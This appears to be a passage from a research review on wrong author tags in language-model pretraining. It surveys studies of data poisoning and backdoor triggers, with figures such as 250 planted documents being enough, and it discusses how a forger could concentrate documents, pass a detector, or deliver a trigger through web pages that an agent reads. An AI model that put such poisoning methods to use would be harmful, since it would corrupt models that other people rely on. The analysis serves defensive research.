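Lowering the error rate from 5% to 0.1% removes 98% of the false statements, but rejecting each one that remains takes about 50 times as much contrary evidence. When the errors are accidental, cleaning up the tag should still reduce the total harm, because 100 false statements can cause at most 100 false beliefs, but the benefit is smaller than the drop in errors suggests. A forger who can get a single document tagged benefits from the cleanup, because the accuracy of the other documents makes the forgery more convincing.

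The experiment only weakly supports this inference. Krasheninnikov and colleagues changed the reliability of both tags together, so the result at 95% could come from growing distrust of the unreliable tag as well as growing trust in the reliable one. There is some evidence for growing distrust. On the question about names, the model did better with a third tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, and it did not occur when they combined the two stages of training.

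The effect may also be weaker in pretraining. It shrank as the researchers increased the batch size, the number of examples used for each parameter update, and nearly disappeared when a batch held almost the whole dataset. The larger batches also made the model worse at the task in general. Pretraining uses large batches too, but each is a tiny part of the corpus, so it isn't clear whether to compare batches by their size or by their share of the data.

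How the model comes to trust a tag is still uncertain. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the process as inferring a source's reliability from the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage may leave the parameters in a state where learning a definition with the reliable tag also changes the answers to related questions. In the standard setup, they could not tell from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced an alias. The model therefore probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers, and leaving the tag out of the prompt would not undo an error.

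### Other tests of learned trust

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect with invented newspapers. The researchers made up 1,000 people and gave them conflicting biographies, one version from each of two groups of newspapers. For some of the people, they added unsourced biographies supporting one version or the other. They then fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested which group's version it favored for the remaining people. The model showed almost no preference when the added biographies were evenly split between the two groups. The more the split leaned toward one group, up to nine to one, the more the model favored that group's version.

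The favored newspapers agreed with the majority about every person who had additional biographies, and only the size of the majority changed, so the nine-to-one ratio does not correspond to an error rate of 10%. The results are more informative about how easily trust can change. Before this training, the model preferred facts in newspaper style to facts in novel style about 64% of the time. Evenly split evidence erased the preference, and a nine-to-one majority for the novels reversed it. Li and colleagues did not test whether the same happens in pretraining.

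Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a tag that is closer to a conditioning tag. It appears in the prompt when the model is in use, and the training loss covers only the document after it, as in MeCo. Each tag in the training data stated a fact, usually a false one, and the document after it treated that fact as true. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source. The rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had therefore learned to trust the tag even on facts it had never trained on, though it often stopped trusting it when a user objected.

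In Sutradhar and Roger's data, the documents always agreed with their tags. Repeating the training with 1%, 5% and 25% of the documents contradicting their tags could show how quickly the model's trust in the tags declines. That would still test belief in stated facts, but it would be closer to the missing experiment on author tags than anything published so far.

Models don't always use what they know about a source. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between a source's reliability and how much models changed their beliefs was 0.03, compared with 0.07 for its popularity. Yet the models' own ratings of the sources were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. One possible reason reliability had so little effect is that the models had only a user's word that the source had made the claim. Even so, strong trust in a tag after narrow training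 does not imply that models weigh sources sensibly in general.

The ordinary meaning of a label such as "written by a human" may also protect against wrong examples less than one might hope. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on documents that asserted false facts, each beginning with a notice that it was false. The notices weakened the models' belief only in the most outlandish facts. When asked directly, the models could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy. Either they did not use this ability during training, or they recognized the documents as false and learned the content anyway.

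### Junk behind a mark of quality

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies, using a label to help them learn facts. One eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The other seven eighths were junk, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people's biographies, most of which never appeared in training. The researchers estimated how many bits of useful knowledge each model stored per parameter, rather than the share of questions it answered correctly.

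With the junk, the models stored as little as a twentieth of what they stored without it, or about half when a special token came before every useful biography. The table compares each case with training on 100 repetitions of each useful fact and no junk.

| Repetitions of each useful fact | Reduction in storage without the token | Reduction with the token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
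| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | Not reported |

The special token works like a quality tag that is never wrong. Nobody told the model what the token meant, and the useful and junk biographies read alike, so without the token the only difference was that the useful facts were repeated many times. Real documents offer more clues, such as style, which often lets a model recognize chatbot text regardless of its tag.

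Allen-Zhu and Li did not put the special token on any junk, but the effect of doing so can be roughly estimated. There are seven junk tokens for each useful one, so if a fraction f of the junk were marked by mistake, junk would make up 7f/(1 + 7f) of the marked text. That is 6.5% at a flip rate of 1%, and 41% at 10%. Most of the benefit would probably survive a 1% flip rate, since over 93% of the marked text would still be useful. If all of the junk were marked, the token would carry no information, and the 20-fold reduction should return. How fast storage would fall between these flip rates is unknown.

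A tag could also help a model learn facts and still produce a lot of unwanted text when a developer uses it to generate. When the junk biographies covered only 1,000 people, and so repeated the same facts many times, they did not reduce the storage of useful facts, even without the special token. But repetitive text is easy to learn, and an ideal model prompted with the tag would reproduce that text as often as it appeared behind that tag in training.

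### Flipping the labels of a filter

In data filtering, labels determine which text the training program skips, and the model never sees the labels. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked each token as medical or not, and the model wasn't trained to predict the medical ones. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the medical loss of the best token-filtered version with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, the unfiltered model needed about 1/30.

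They then flipped the labels at random with probability r, in both directions, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters. Even before any flips, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. The total error rate is therefore

error rate = 0.11·(1 − r) + 0.89·r = 0.11 + 0.78r

Flipping 1% of the labels raises the error rate to 11.8%, flipping 10% raises it to 18.8%, and flipping half raises it to 50%. The filter lost much of its effect with the first small increases in the error rate, and later increases reduced it less. Rathi and Radford describe the decline as a power law, which means that each doubling of the error rate, such as from 11% to 22% or from 22% to 44%, divides the filter's effect by the same factor.

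The curve starts at 11%, so it doesn't cover filters that are wrong only 1% of the time. The reference labels also came from an automatic method and contained some mistakes.

The steep start of Rathi and Radford's curve probably reflects how models acquire knowledge. A model learns more from the first few pages on a subject than from the same number of pages added to a large collection, so a filter that lets through 1% of the medical text lets through more than 1% of what the model could learn from it. Steering with a tag is different, because an ideal model's wrong outputs increase only in proportion to the share of documents with the wrong tag. The curve is therefore poor evidence that the first few wrong tags ruin a tag. It is more relevant when the wrongly tagged documents contain a skill that the model could not learn elsewhere.

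Rathi and Radford's remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold so that the training program skips everything that might be medical, including some text that isn't. In one series of runs, they removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Broader filtering gave a better balance between losing medical knowledge and keeping the rest, provided the model was large enough to learn the other subjects from what remained. But it also made the models worse in general. A developer who uses tags could similarly withhold "written by a human" from every doubtful document, which should do less harm because the text stays in the training data.

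Random flips are a mild test, since real classifiers make systematic errors. Rathi and Radford also trained a stronger classifier on a weak one's labels. The stronger classifier improved on the weak one when the labels applied to single tokens, but did consistently worse when they applied to whole documents. Author tags usually apply to whole documents, so a new detector trained on an old one's decisions is unlikely to correct the old one's mistakes.

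### Hiding unwanted text from the labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed selective gradient masking, a method that is meant to work even when the labels miss part of the unwanted text. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. They trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. In each layer of the main model, which had 64 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units for Spanish.

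For a story labelled Spanish, the training program then calculates the usual parameter changes but applies only those in the reserved part. For a quarter of the English stories, it switches the reserved part off so that the model learns to write English without it. It trains the whole network as usual on stories without a label. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove most of the model's Spanish.

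To imitate a classifier that misses things, Shilov and colleagues hid some of the Spanish stories among the unlabelled ones. They measured how much Spanish the rest of the network had learned from them:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much / hidden Spanish tokens

When they hid 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, the final model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage is the ratio of the second number to the first, about 0.7%. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% when they hid up to 40% of the Spanish. With ordinary filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every story the filter misses.

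Larger models also leaked consistently less in a comparison of four models with between 8 and 64 million parameters. The reserved part did not grow with the network, so a larger reserved part does not explain the improvement. The researchers' explanation is that once the reserved part has begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories mainly change that part too. Measurements of the parameter changes support this.

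In tag-conditioned pretraining, a chatbot document mislabeled as human might likewise mainly change the parts of the network that already handle chatbot text, even without masking. This wouldn't make the tag more reliable. Gradient masking works because the developer deletes the reserved part, but a tag-conditioned model keeps all its parameters and can still write like a chatbot.

Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than chatbot text is from human text. In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. At the same level of general knowledge, their method removed more biology than filtering did. It also lowered general performance to that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute. The models were small, and the researchers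 measured only loss, which may not reflect what the models can do.

### Getting a filtered skill back

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, while Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate labels. Results in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) suggest that both can be true.

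In one experiment, they trained models on chess games but withheld the training signal for most replies to check. The models still read these moves but were not trained to predict them. Let f be the fraction of replies that kept the signal. The odds that a model gave to a legal reply, as opposed to one that left the king in danger, followed the formula

odds(f) = f·odds(1) + (1 − f)·odds(0)

Here odds(1) is the odds for a model trained on all the replies and odds(0) is the odds for one trained on none, when all three models predict the other moves equally well. For replies to check, the formula worked without fitting. It also worked for country capitals in language models with seven billion parameters, but several other skills needed fitted corrections.

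The formula implies that a small leak through a filter matters more as a model improves. Early in training, a model with no signal for replies to check had about 13% of the odds of a fully trained one, because the other moves had taught it something about the danger to the king. Keeping 1% of the signal would raise its odds by only 7%. Later in training, removing all the signal left a wider gap. The figure had fallen to about 1.4%, and keeping 1% of the signal would raise the odds by 69%.

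Marosi and Antal also tested how quickly a model would catch up once they restored the missing data. They filtered out 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the remaining text. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on the unfiltered text. After they restored the Rust documents, it closed half of the gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. They also trained 12 smaller models without documents about astronomy, about Rust or in Chinese, and 11 of these closed half of their gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the tokens from the missing domain that training from scratch required.

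The saving depended on how well the new material fitted what the model already knew. In chess, the researchers also tried to teach an arbitrary rule that scrambled the correct replies to check. A model learning from scratch picked it up as easily as the real rule, but a model that already knew chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data.

These experiments add the missing text back all at once, whereas wrong tags are usually scattered throughout training. They also measure skill, and a model can have a skill without the tag controlling it. Still, given their results, it is unsafe to assume that a few hundred wrongly tagged proofs are too few to learn from. A model that has already learned mathematics and chatbot prose from other documents has most of what it needs to write such proofs.

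A model can also learn a good deal about a skill without any examples of it. Marosi and Antal trained some chess models only on games without checks, then had them rank the legal replies to the first check in new games. The top-ranked reply was the move actually played in 65% to 68% of the games, compared with 68% to 71% for models that had trained on checks. This gives some support to Hubinger and colleagues' argument that a model could predict a kind of author missing from its training data. However, the rules of chess are the same in every game, and it is much less clear that ordinary text contains enough information to predict how a superhuman AI would write.

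## Whether a few forged documents matter through triggers or average drift

A forger can change what a model writes after a trusted tag in two ways. They can plant enough wrongly tagged documents to change the output on ordinary prompts, which is average drift. Or they can plant a few that share a trigger, a rare feature such as an odd phrase, so that the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains it. The first method needs far more forgeries than the second, so people thinking of different methods will disagree about whether a few forgeries matter.

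### The two arguments

The argument for ignoring rare forgeries relies on the mixture formula, in which wrong output is proportional to the share of a tag's documents that are wrongly tagged. A broad tag covers millions of documents and a forger can plant only a limited number, so by this argument the forgeries do little harm. If a detector's mistakes already put the wrongly tagged share at 1%, a forger who raises it to 1.0025% hardly changes the output.

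The opposing argument is that a few forged documents can be enough, however small their share of the corpus. A model needs some number of examples to learn an exception such as "after this phrase, write nonsense". Documents without the phrase neither support nor contradict the exception, so adding more of them should not raise that number. A larger corpus therefore gives the forger more places to plant documents without requiring more forgeries.

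These arguments are compatible, because the drift argument is about output averaged over ordinary prompts and the trigger argument is about output for one kind of prompt. But both depend on premises that need evidence. The drift argument depends on average harm shrinking in proportion to the share of forgeries, and the trigger argument depends on the number of examples a model needs to learn a trigger staying constant as the corpus grows.

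### Does the number stay constant?

The best evidence on triggers comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training data, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models trained on more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs.

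The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of text sampled with and without the trigger, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered an increase of 50 a success, and with 250 documents the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of all sizes began to respond to the trigger after a similar number of planted documents. If the planted documents' share of the training text had determined success, the attack should have been much weaker in the largest model.

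Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. The trigger's success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. In fine-tuning experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough to make the model switch language more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

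The required number does depend on other things, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. In the fine-tuning experiments, the number rose from 20 to 90 when Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. The 250-document result therefore applies to a particular behavior and training recipe.

Without the trigger, the models behaved almost normally. One Pythia model with the language trigger scored within a percentage point of the original on eight benchmarks. At first, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes also caused the switch, but this mostly stopped with further training on clean text. Success rates for the trigger itself started near 100% and declined more slowly during this training, at a speed that varied with how the planted examples had been distributed.

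Fine-tuning the Pythia model to answer German questions in English reduced the trigger's success rate almost to zero. This test favored the developer, because the fine-tuning targeted exactly the behavior that the trigger produced. A developer who does not know what a forger has planted cannot target it as precisely.

No published experiment appears to have repeated the pretraining result on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Large production models train on far more text, such as StepFun's model, which trained on 17.2 trillion tokens, about 66 times as many as the largest model tested. In that corpus, 420,000 planted tokens would be about one in 41 million. The trend suggests that they might still be enough, but this is an extrapolation.

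### Harder behaviors need more documents

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether triggers survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot in an earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models with 604 million to seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. In the main runs, planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

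One trigger made the fine-tuned models write gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts. Without it, their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models by the same measure. Another trigger made the models repeat their prompts, which could expose private instructions. A third was meant to make them comply with harmful requests. It often made their answers incoherent but did not measurably increase unsafe answers after fine-tuning. The gibberish trigger still clearly worked when Zhang and colleagues reduced the share of planted text to 0.001%.

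Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complicated behavior. They trained models with up to four billion parameters to operate a computer by writing commands. They planted text only in the pretraining data, intended to make the models write a harmful command when a trigger appeared. When 0.1% of that data was planted, the largest model wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts with a rare trigger and 92.7% of prompts with a trigger that can occur in ordinary requests. The two kinds of trigger came with different kinds of request, which may explain part of the difference.

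With 250 planted documents, none of the five models ever wrote the command. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model wrote it on 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues trained each model only once, and the results were noisy, since 50,000 documents gave a lower rate, 0.8%.

This apparent contradiction with Souly and colleagues may be partly due to document length. The shares of training data that Hu and colleagues planted imply about 200 tokens per document, compared with an average of 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' 250 documents therefore contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many. Length cannot explain the whole difference, because 2,500 of the short documents contained slightly more text than 250 of the long ones and still had only a weak effect. The harmful command was probably harder to learn than gibberish, and it also had to persist through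 several stages of clean training.

### Shifts without a trigger

Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack used no trigger. They planted text that favored one product over a competitor or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the models still leaned toward the planted answers after fine-tuning when asked new questions about the same comparisons. Two of the three triggered behaviors also survived fine-tuning at that share.

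The gibberish trigger had an extreme effect, but only on prompts that contained it. The shift in beliefs was less dramatic but could affect anyone who asked about the targeted products or facts.

This shift was in effect a response to an ordinary trigger, the subject of the question, rather than average drift. The planted text covered 100 specific comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues measured the shift only on those. If the text covered them evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data.

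A later study, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), shows how such a shift grows. The researchers trained each model with planted text about a single product comparison, then checked how often it assigned a higher probability to an answer favoring the promoted product than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows the increase for some of the poisoned models before fine-tuning, averaged over three comparisons. The token counts are calculated from the training budget of about 40 tokens per parameter.

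| Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Planted tokens | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |
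| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 |

The shift was far from proportional to the planted share. In the largest model, multiplying the share by 100 less than doubled the increase. The number of planted tokens predicts the results better. About 270,000 tokens raised the preference by 10 or 11 points whether they made up 0.01% of a small model's data or 0.001% of a larger model's. The match is imperfect in the rows with 520,000 and 600,000 tokens, and larger models may also learn more from each token. Still, the absolute number of planted tokens seems to matter for some untriggered shifts as well as for triggers.

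Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect in larger models. In the model with 1.3 billion parameters, increases of 11 to 19 points fell to between 2 and 3 points. The test measures only which of two answers the model gives a higher probability, so it does not show how often a model would write the planted claim.

The next table compares the four studies at roughly similar amounts of planted text.

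| Study | Planted behavior | Planted tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | Worked at every model size, before fine-tuning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million | Clearly worked after fine-tuning |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a product, no trigger | 520,000 | Increase of 11.2 points, or 2.3 after fine-tuning |
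| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a rare trigger | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts in up to 32 attempts, after fine-tuning |

The same amount of text, a few hundred thousand tokens, can thus almost completely control one behavior and have very little effect on another.

### Forgeries with and without competition

Local wrong share explains why a tiny overall wrong share can still have a large effect. Suppose 10 million genuine documents carry the tag "written by a human" and a forger adds 250 chatbot documents with the same tag. The forgeries make up 0.0025% of the tagged documents. To raise the overall wrong share by one percentage point, the forger would need about 100,000 forgeries, 400 times as many.

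But when a prompt contains a trigger, the model continues it like the kind of document that contains the trigger. If all 250 forged documents match the prompt, the share of matching tagged documents that are forged depends on how many genuine ones also match.

| Genuine tagged documents that match the prompt | Local wrong share from 250 matching forgeries |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0025% |
| 100,000 | 0.25% |
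| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 10 | 96% |
| None | 100% |

By contrast, 100,000 forgeries scattered evenly over all kinds of document would produce a local wrong share of about 1% in every row with enough documents for a meaningful average. Common contexts contain a great many genuine documents to offset the forgeries, but rare ones may contain none.

The table describes an ideal model with unlimited data. A real model will not conclude much from a single document, even if no other document matches the prompt. It may instead fall back on what the tag usually means. A standard formula for estimating a proportion from few examples gives a rough picture of this:

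estimated local wrong share = (k + w·ε) / (k + n + w)

Here k is the number of matching forgeries, n is the number of matching genuine documents, and ε is the overall share of the tag's uses that are wrong. The weight w is the number of matching documents that would count as much as the tag's general meaning. Nobody has measured w for a language model, and real models may not follow the formula closely.

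When n is large, w has little effect and the forger needs a large share of the matching documents. When n is zero and ε is tiny, the estimate is about k/(k + w), so for a given w it depends only on the number of forgeries. If w were 100, ten forgeries would give an estimate of 9% and 250 would give 71%. The other 10 million documents don't enter the calculation, so the required number could stay the same in a much larger corpus.

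The rest of the corpus could still matter through w. If a tag has been equally reliable on every subject, it is likely to be as reliable on a new one, so w should be large. If the tag has often failed on particular subjects, the model should learn another exception more quickly. A reliable author tag may therefore be harder to override with a trigger, even though its reliability makes false claims more persuasive.

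Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) find a similar result in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They analyze a simplified model that has to learn many separate quantities, where each training example gives information about only one. If each quantity has plenty of genuine examples, these dilute the bad ones for every quantity. The error in each quantity is then proportional to ε, the share of bad examples, and the average squared error is proportional to ε². If each quantity has only a few genuine examples, most receive no bad example and are unaffected, but the rest have large errors, so the average squared error is proportional to ε.

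When the bad share ε is 0.01%, ε² is 0.000001%, which is 10,000 times smaller. This comparison ignores constants and holds the size of each bad example fixed, but it shows how scarce data can turn a negligible average error into a serious one. The theory covers linear regression, which is much simpler than training a language model.

Halder and colleagues also tested the drift argument's premise on language models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They corrupted varying shares of the training tokens and measured the increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase followed a power law, Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted share, C is a constant and the exponent a is not a whole number, so average harm was not proportional to the share of bad data. The exponent also changed with model size and during training.

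The value of a matters when extrapolating to rare forgeries. Reducing the share from 1% to 0.0025% reduces the harm by a factor of 400 if a is 1, but only by a factor of 20 if a is 0.5. Halder and colleagues warn that their law may not hold for very small shares, and perplexity on clean text is a poor measure of whether output matches a tag. The mixture formula is a better guide to that, and it implies that 250 forgeries have a negligible effect on the average.

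### Honest requests as unplanned triggers

An ordinary, honest request can act as a trigger, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a user asks for a guide to repairing a rare type of loom, and the only tagged guides to that loom are chatbot documents that a detector missed. All the evidence behind the tag for this request is then wrong.

Random error seldom creates a strong trigger of this kind. If 1% of tagged documents are wrong and only one document matches a request, that document has a 1% chance of being wrong, but one document is probably too few for the model to learn an exception. If five documents match, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 10 billion. Even across millions of subjects, random error will almost never leave a model with dozens of wrong examples and no right ones.

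Systematic tagging errors can easily cluster on one subject, as a forger's documents would. If a detector fails on repair guides full of part numbers, it may miss every chatbot-written guide to a particular loom. That could leave 250 mistagged documents on a subject with few genuine ones. An accidental trigger may even be more likely than a forger's to come up in use, because it is a subject people want to know about.

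Hu and colleagues' experiment gives some evidence that models can learn this ordinary kind of trigger. Their ordinary trigger was a pattern with many variants, and they tested the models on variants that appeared in none of the planted documents. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the largest model wrote the harmful command on 92.0% of prompts with new variants and 92.2% of prompts with familiar ones, so it had learned the pattern instead of memorizing a list. A wrong tag on a few dozen loom guides could likewise affect requests about related machines. However, Hu and colleagues' planted documents made up 0.1% of the data, a far larger share than an accidental cluster on one subject would make up.

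### Tags on few documents

The same number of forgeries makes up a larger share of the documents under a narrow tag than under a broad one. If 10,000 documents carry a tag for identity-checked authors, adding 250 forgeries brings the share of wrongly tagged documents to 2.4%, and about 100 are enough for 1%. If 1,000 documents carry the tag, 250 forgeries make up a fifth of the total. With a narrow tag, the forger no longer needs a trigger, because causing average drift takes about as few documents as planting a trigger does.

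Combining a broad tag with a small language has a similar effect to narrowing the tag. A corpus with 10 million human-tagged documents might include only 2,000 in Icelandic. If the forger adds 250 Icelandic forgeries, the local wrong share for Icelandic requests is 11%. Graf and colleagues suggest that planted text could more easily saturate languages with little text online, but they did not test this.

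### Forgeries on one topic

A forger can also concentrate on a topic that many people ask about. Suppose that 20,000 of the 10 million documents are about home insurance. If all 250 forgeries are on that topic, they make up 1.2% of the documents about it. To reach 50%, the forger would need 20,000 forgeries, which would raise the tag's overall wrong share by only 0.2 percentage points.

However, it may be better to measure the share of forgeries within a narrower subject than the whole topic. If only 100 genuine documents compare two insurance companies, adding 250 forgeries makes 71% of the documents on that comparison forged. Most documents relevant to a general question about home insurance would still be genuine. This may be why Graf and colleagues saw large shifts from tiny shares, since few ordinary documents argue directly that one of the two products in their study is better. They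 did not count the competing documents, so this explanation is a guess.

Concentrating planted text on one topic is also easier than shifting the average. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of crawled web pages both accept comments and would carry a planted comment into the training data after filtering. By that estimate, each document takes the same number of attempts on any suitable topic, so shifting the average by 1% would take about 400 times as many attempts as reaching 250 documents. If the developer assigns tags by website, the comment also inherits the page's tag. But most of the page would be genuine, so a comment is weaker evidence about the tag than a wholly forged document.

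### Who chooses the prompts

Whether a trigger does harm depends on how often it appears in prompts. Suppose the trigger appears in ten genuine documents as well as the 250 forgeries, so its local wrong share is 96%. If ordinary users write prompts that resemble the genuine documents, about one prompt in a million contains the trigger. The table compares this case with two others, assuming an ideal model and no other tagging errors.

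| Who chooses the prompts | Prompts with the trigger | Wrong output from 250 forgeries with a trigger | Wrong output from 100,000 scattered forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 1% |
| Users working on the forger's subject | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The forger | 100% | 96% | 1% |

For ordinary users, scattered forgeries are 10,000 times as harmful as the trigger. If the forger chooses the prompts, the trigger is almost 100 times as harmful as scattered forgeries. Both figures depend on the prompts as well as the model, since only the set of prompts changes from row to row.

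A forger who isn't the user can still get a trigger into the prompt if the model reads web pages or messages while working. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the rare trigger arrived this way, in background text attached to a harmless task. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts would be unlikely to find such a trigger.

Researchers who want exceptionally strong work from a model are between these extremes. They are not trying to set off a trigger, but their requests are deliberately unusual, and a forger may be able to guess the subject years in advance. The forger could then plant documents on the expected research question and wait for honest users to ask it. Hubinger and colleagues worry about an extreme version of this, in which a malign AI anticipates its readers' prompts.

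With the rare trigger at a planted share of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' largest model wrote the harmful command in 1.8% of individual attempts. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, the command would have appeared at least once in 32 attempts on roughly 40% of prompts, but it did so on only 10.5%. The harmful responses were therefore concentrated on certain prompts, so the risk depended on the rest of the prompt as well as the trigger.

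### A change of author is untested

In these experiments, triggers made models write gibberish, switch language, repeat their prompts, comply with harmful requests or write a harmful command. None of the experiments gave planted documents a trusted author tag and then checked whether a trigger changed the apparent author. It is therefore unknown whether 250 forgeries could make a model produce chatbot text when given the tag "written by a human".

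The model might need to learn very little from the forged documents, because it can already write like a chatbot and would only have to learn when to do so. The closest comparison is switching to German, since that model could already write some German and had to learn when to use it. The language-switching result is therefore more relevant to author tags than the gibberish result, but it came from a model trained without tags.

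A change of author could take more examples to learn than a sudden switch to gibberish or German. Every correctly tagged document supports the rule that human text follows the human tag. If some tags are already wrong, the model also gives mismatches some probability, so learning an exception from the forged documents lowers the loss less. With 1% of tags wrong, learning the trigger perfectly would lower the loss by at most 4.6 nats per forged document, spread over the first few sentences. The model probably gives a much lower probability to a switch to gibberish or German in the middle of a page, so learning to predict one would lower the loss more.

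In Souly and colleagues' experiments, triggers faded during training on clean text that presumably contained no examples of the trigger. During MeCo's cooldown, the model trains on untagged documents, so it gets no more forgeries behind the tag, but also no genuine tagged documents that could correct them. A forged exception might also fade during this cooldown, either alone or along with the tag's ordinary meaning.

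A change of author would also be harder to notice than any of the behaviors in these experiments, such as switching to gibberish or German, because competent chatbot prose after a human tag looks like a success unless someone checks whose writing it resembles. A first test need not be expensive, since even Souly and colleagues' smallest models, with 600 million parameters, responded to 250 planted documents.

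## Limiting the damage from wrong tags

A developer who suspects some tags are wrong can withhold tags from doubtful documents, correct the model for known error rates, strengthen the tag's effect with guidance, or audit the tagged documents. All four work better against random errors than against forgeries. Most of the experimental evidence comes from image generators, and the calculations below assume an ideal model.

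### Withholding the tag from doubtful documents

A detector usually gives each document a score, and the developer picks the score above which a document gets the tag "written by a human". Raising this threshold removes both correct and wrong tags, so it lowers the share of tags that are wrong only if it removes a larger fraction of the wrong tags than of the correct ones. Removing half of the tags at random, for example, would leave that share unchanged.

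The table shows the trade-off for a corpus of 750,000 human documents and 250,000 chatbot documents, assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve and that the two averages are three standard deviations apart. The last column shows the result if 1% of the chatbot documents get the same scores as human writing.

| Human documents that keep the tag | Ordinary chatbot documents that get it | Wrong share | Wrong share if 1% of chatbot documents score like human ones |
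|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 84% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.13% | 0.09% | 0.42% |
| 16% | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.34% |

Moving from the second row to the third removes two fifths of the correct tags and cuts the share of wrong tags tenfold. In the last column, though, that share never falls below about 0.33%. The chatbot documents that the detector misclassifies lose their tags at the same rate as the human ones, so no threshold can separate the two.

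Forgeries are even worse, because a forger can test documents against a detector before publishing them. Suppose 250 forgeries and 100 genuine documents cover a subject, so the local wrong share is 71%. If the developer adopts the strictest threshold in the table and every forgery passes it, only 16 genuine documents keep the tag, and the local wrong share rises to 94%.

Losing correct tags seems to do little harm, since Gao and colleagues lost only a few tenths of a benchmark point when they marked much of their text "unknown". An experiment with images also favors a small, accurate set of labels. In *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada (2018) trained image generators on either a million photographs of clothing from shopping websites, with only 61.5% of the labels right, or 50,000 photographs whose labels people had checked. To test whether the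 generated images matched their labels, they trained a classifier on those images and tried it on real photographs. For the two types of generator they tested, the classifier was right 57% and 54% of the time when the generator had trained on the small set, and 50% and 49% when it had trained on the large one.

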